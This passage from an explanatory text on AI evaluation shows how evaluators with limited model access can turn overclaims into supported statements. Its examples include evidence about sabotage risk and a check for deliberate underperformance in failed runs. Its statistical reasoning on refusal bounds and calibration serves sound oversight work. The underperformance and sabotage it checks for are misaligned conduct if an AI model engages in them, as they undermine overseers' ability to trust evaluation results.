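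A conclusion may also rest on evidence from outside the tests. In a March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic outcomes was very low but not negligible. It added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. The same confidence would therefore not be justified for a model that nobody has used yet.

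The table below rewrites four invented overclaims as statements that ordinary access can support.

| Overclaim | Supported claim |
|---|---|
| The model never gives instructions for making the toxin. | There was no instance in 10,000 runs, with 100 runs of each of 100 prompts. The average probability is therefore at most about 3 in 10,000 on these prompts at the provider's settings. |
| The model is well calibrated. | When the model stated 90% confidence, it was right on 168 of 200 questions (84%, with a 95% interval from 78% to 88%). The provider did not return token probabilities. |
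| The model did not underperform on purpose. | Readers found no sign of deliberate underperformance in the logs and reasoning summaries of 60 failed runs. The provider withheld the raw reasoning, which might have shown signs that these records did not. |
| Model A reasons better than model B. | In the first week of November, product A scored 8 points higher than product B on the same 200 questions, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The test can't separate the models from their system prompts, filters and sampling settings. |

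The toxin claim should also include the judge's error rate and the weaker bound for any single prompt, which is about 3%. Rewriting the calibration example changes its conclusion. The interval lies entirely below 90%, so the model was overconfident on these questions.

Evaluators with limited access don't have to qualify every claim. If a model wrote a working attack on a test server and the evaluator kept the transcript, "this system can write such an attack" is true whatever the provider withheld. A general warning about limited access would only make a solid finding look doubtful.
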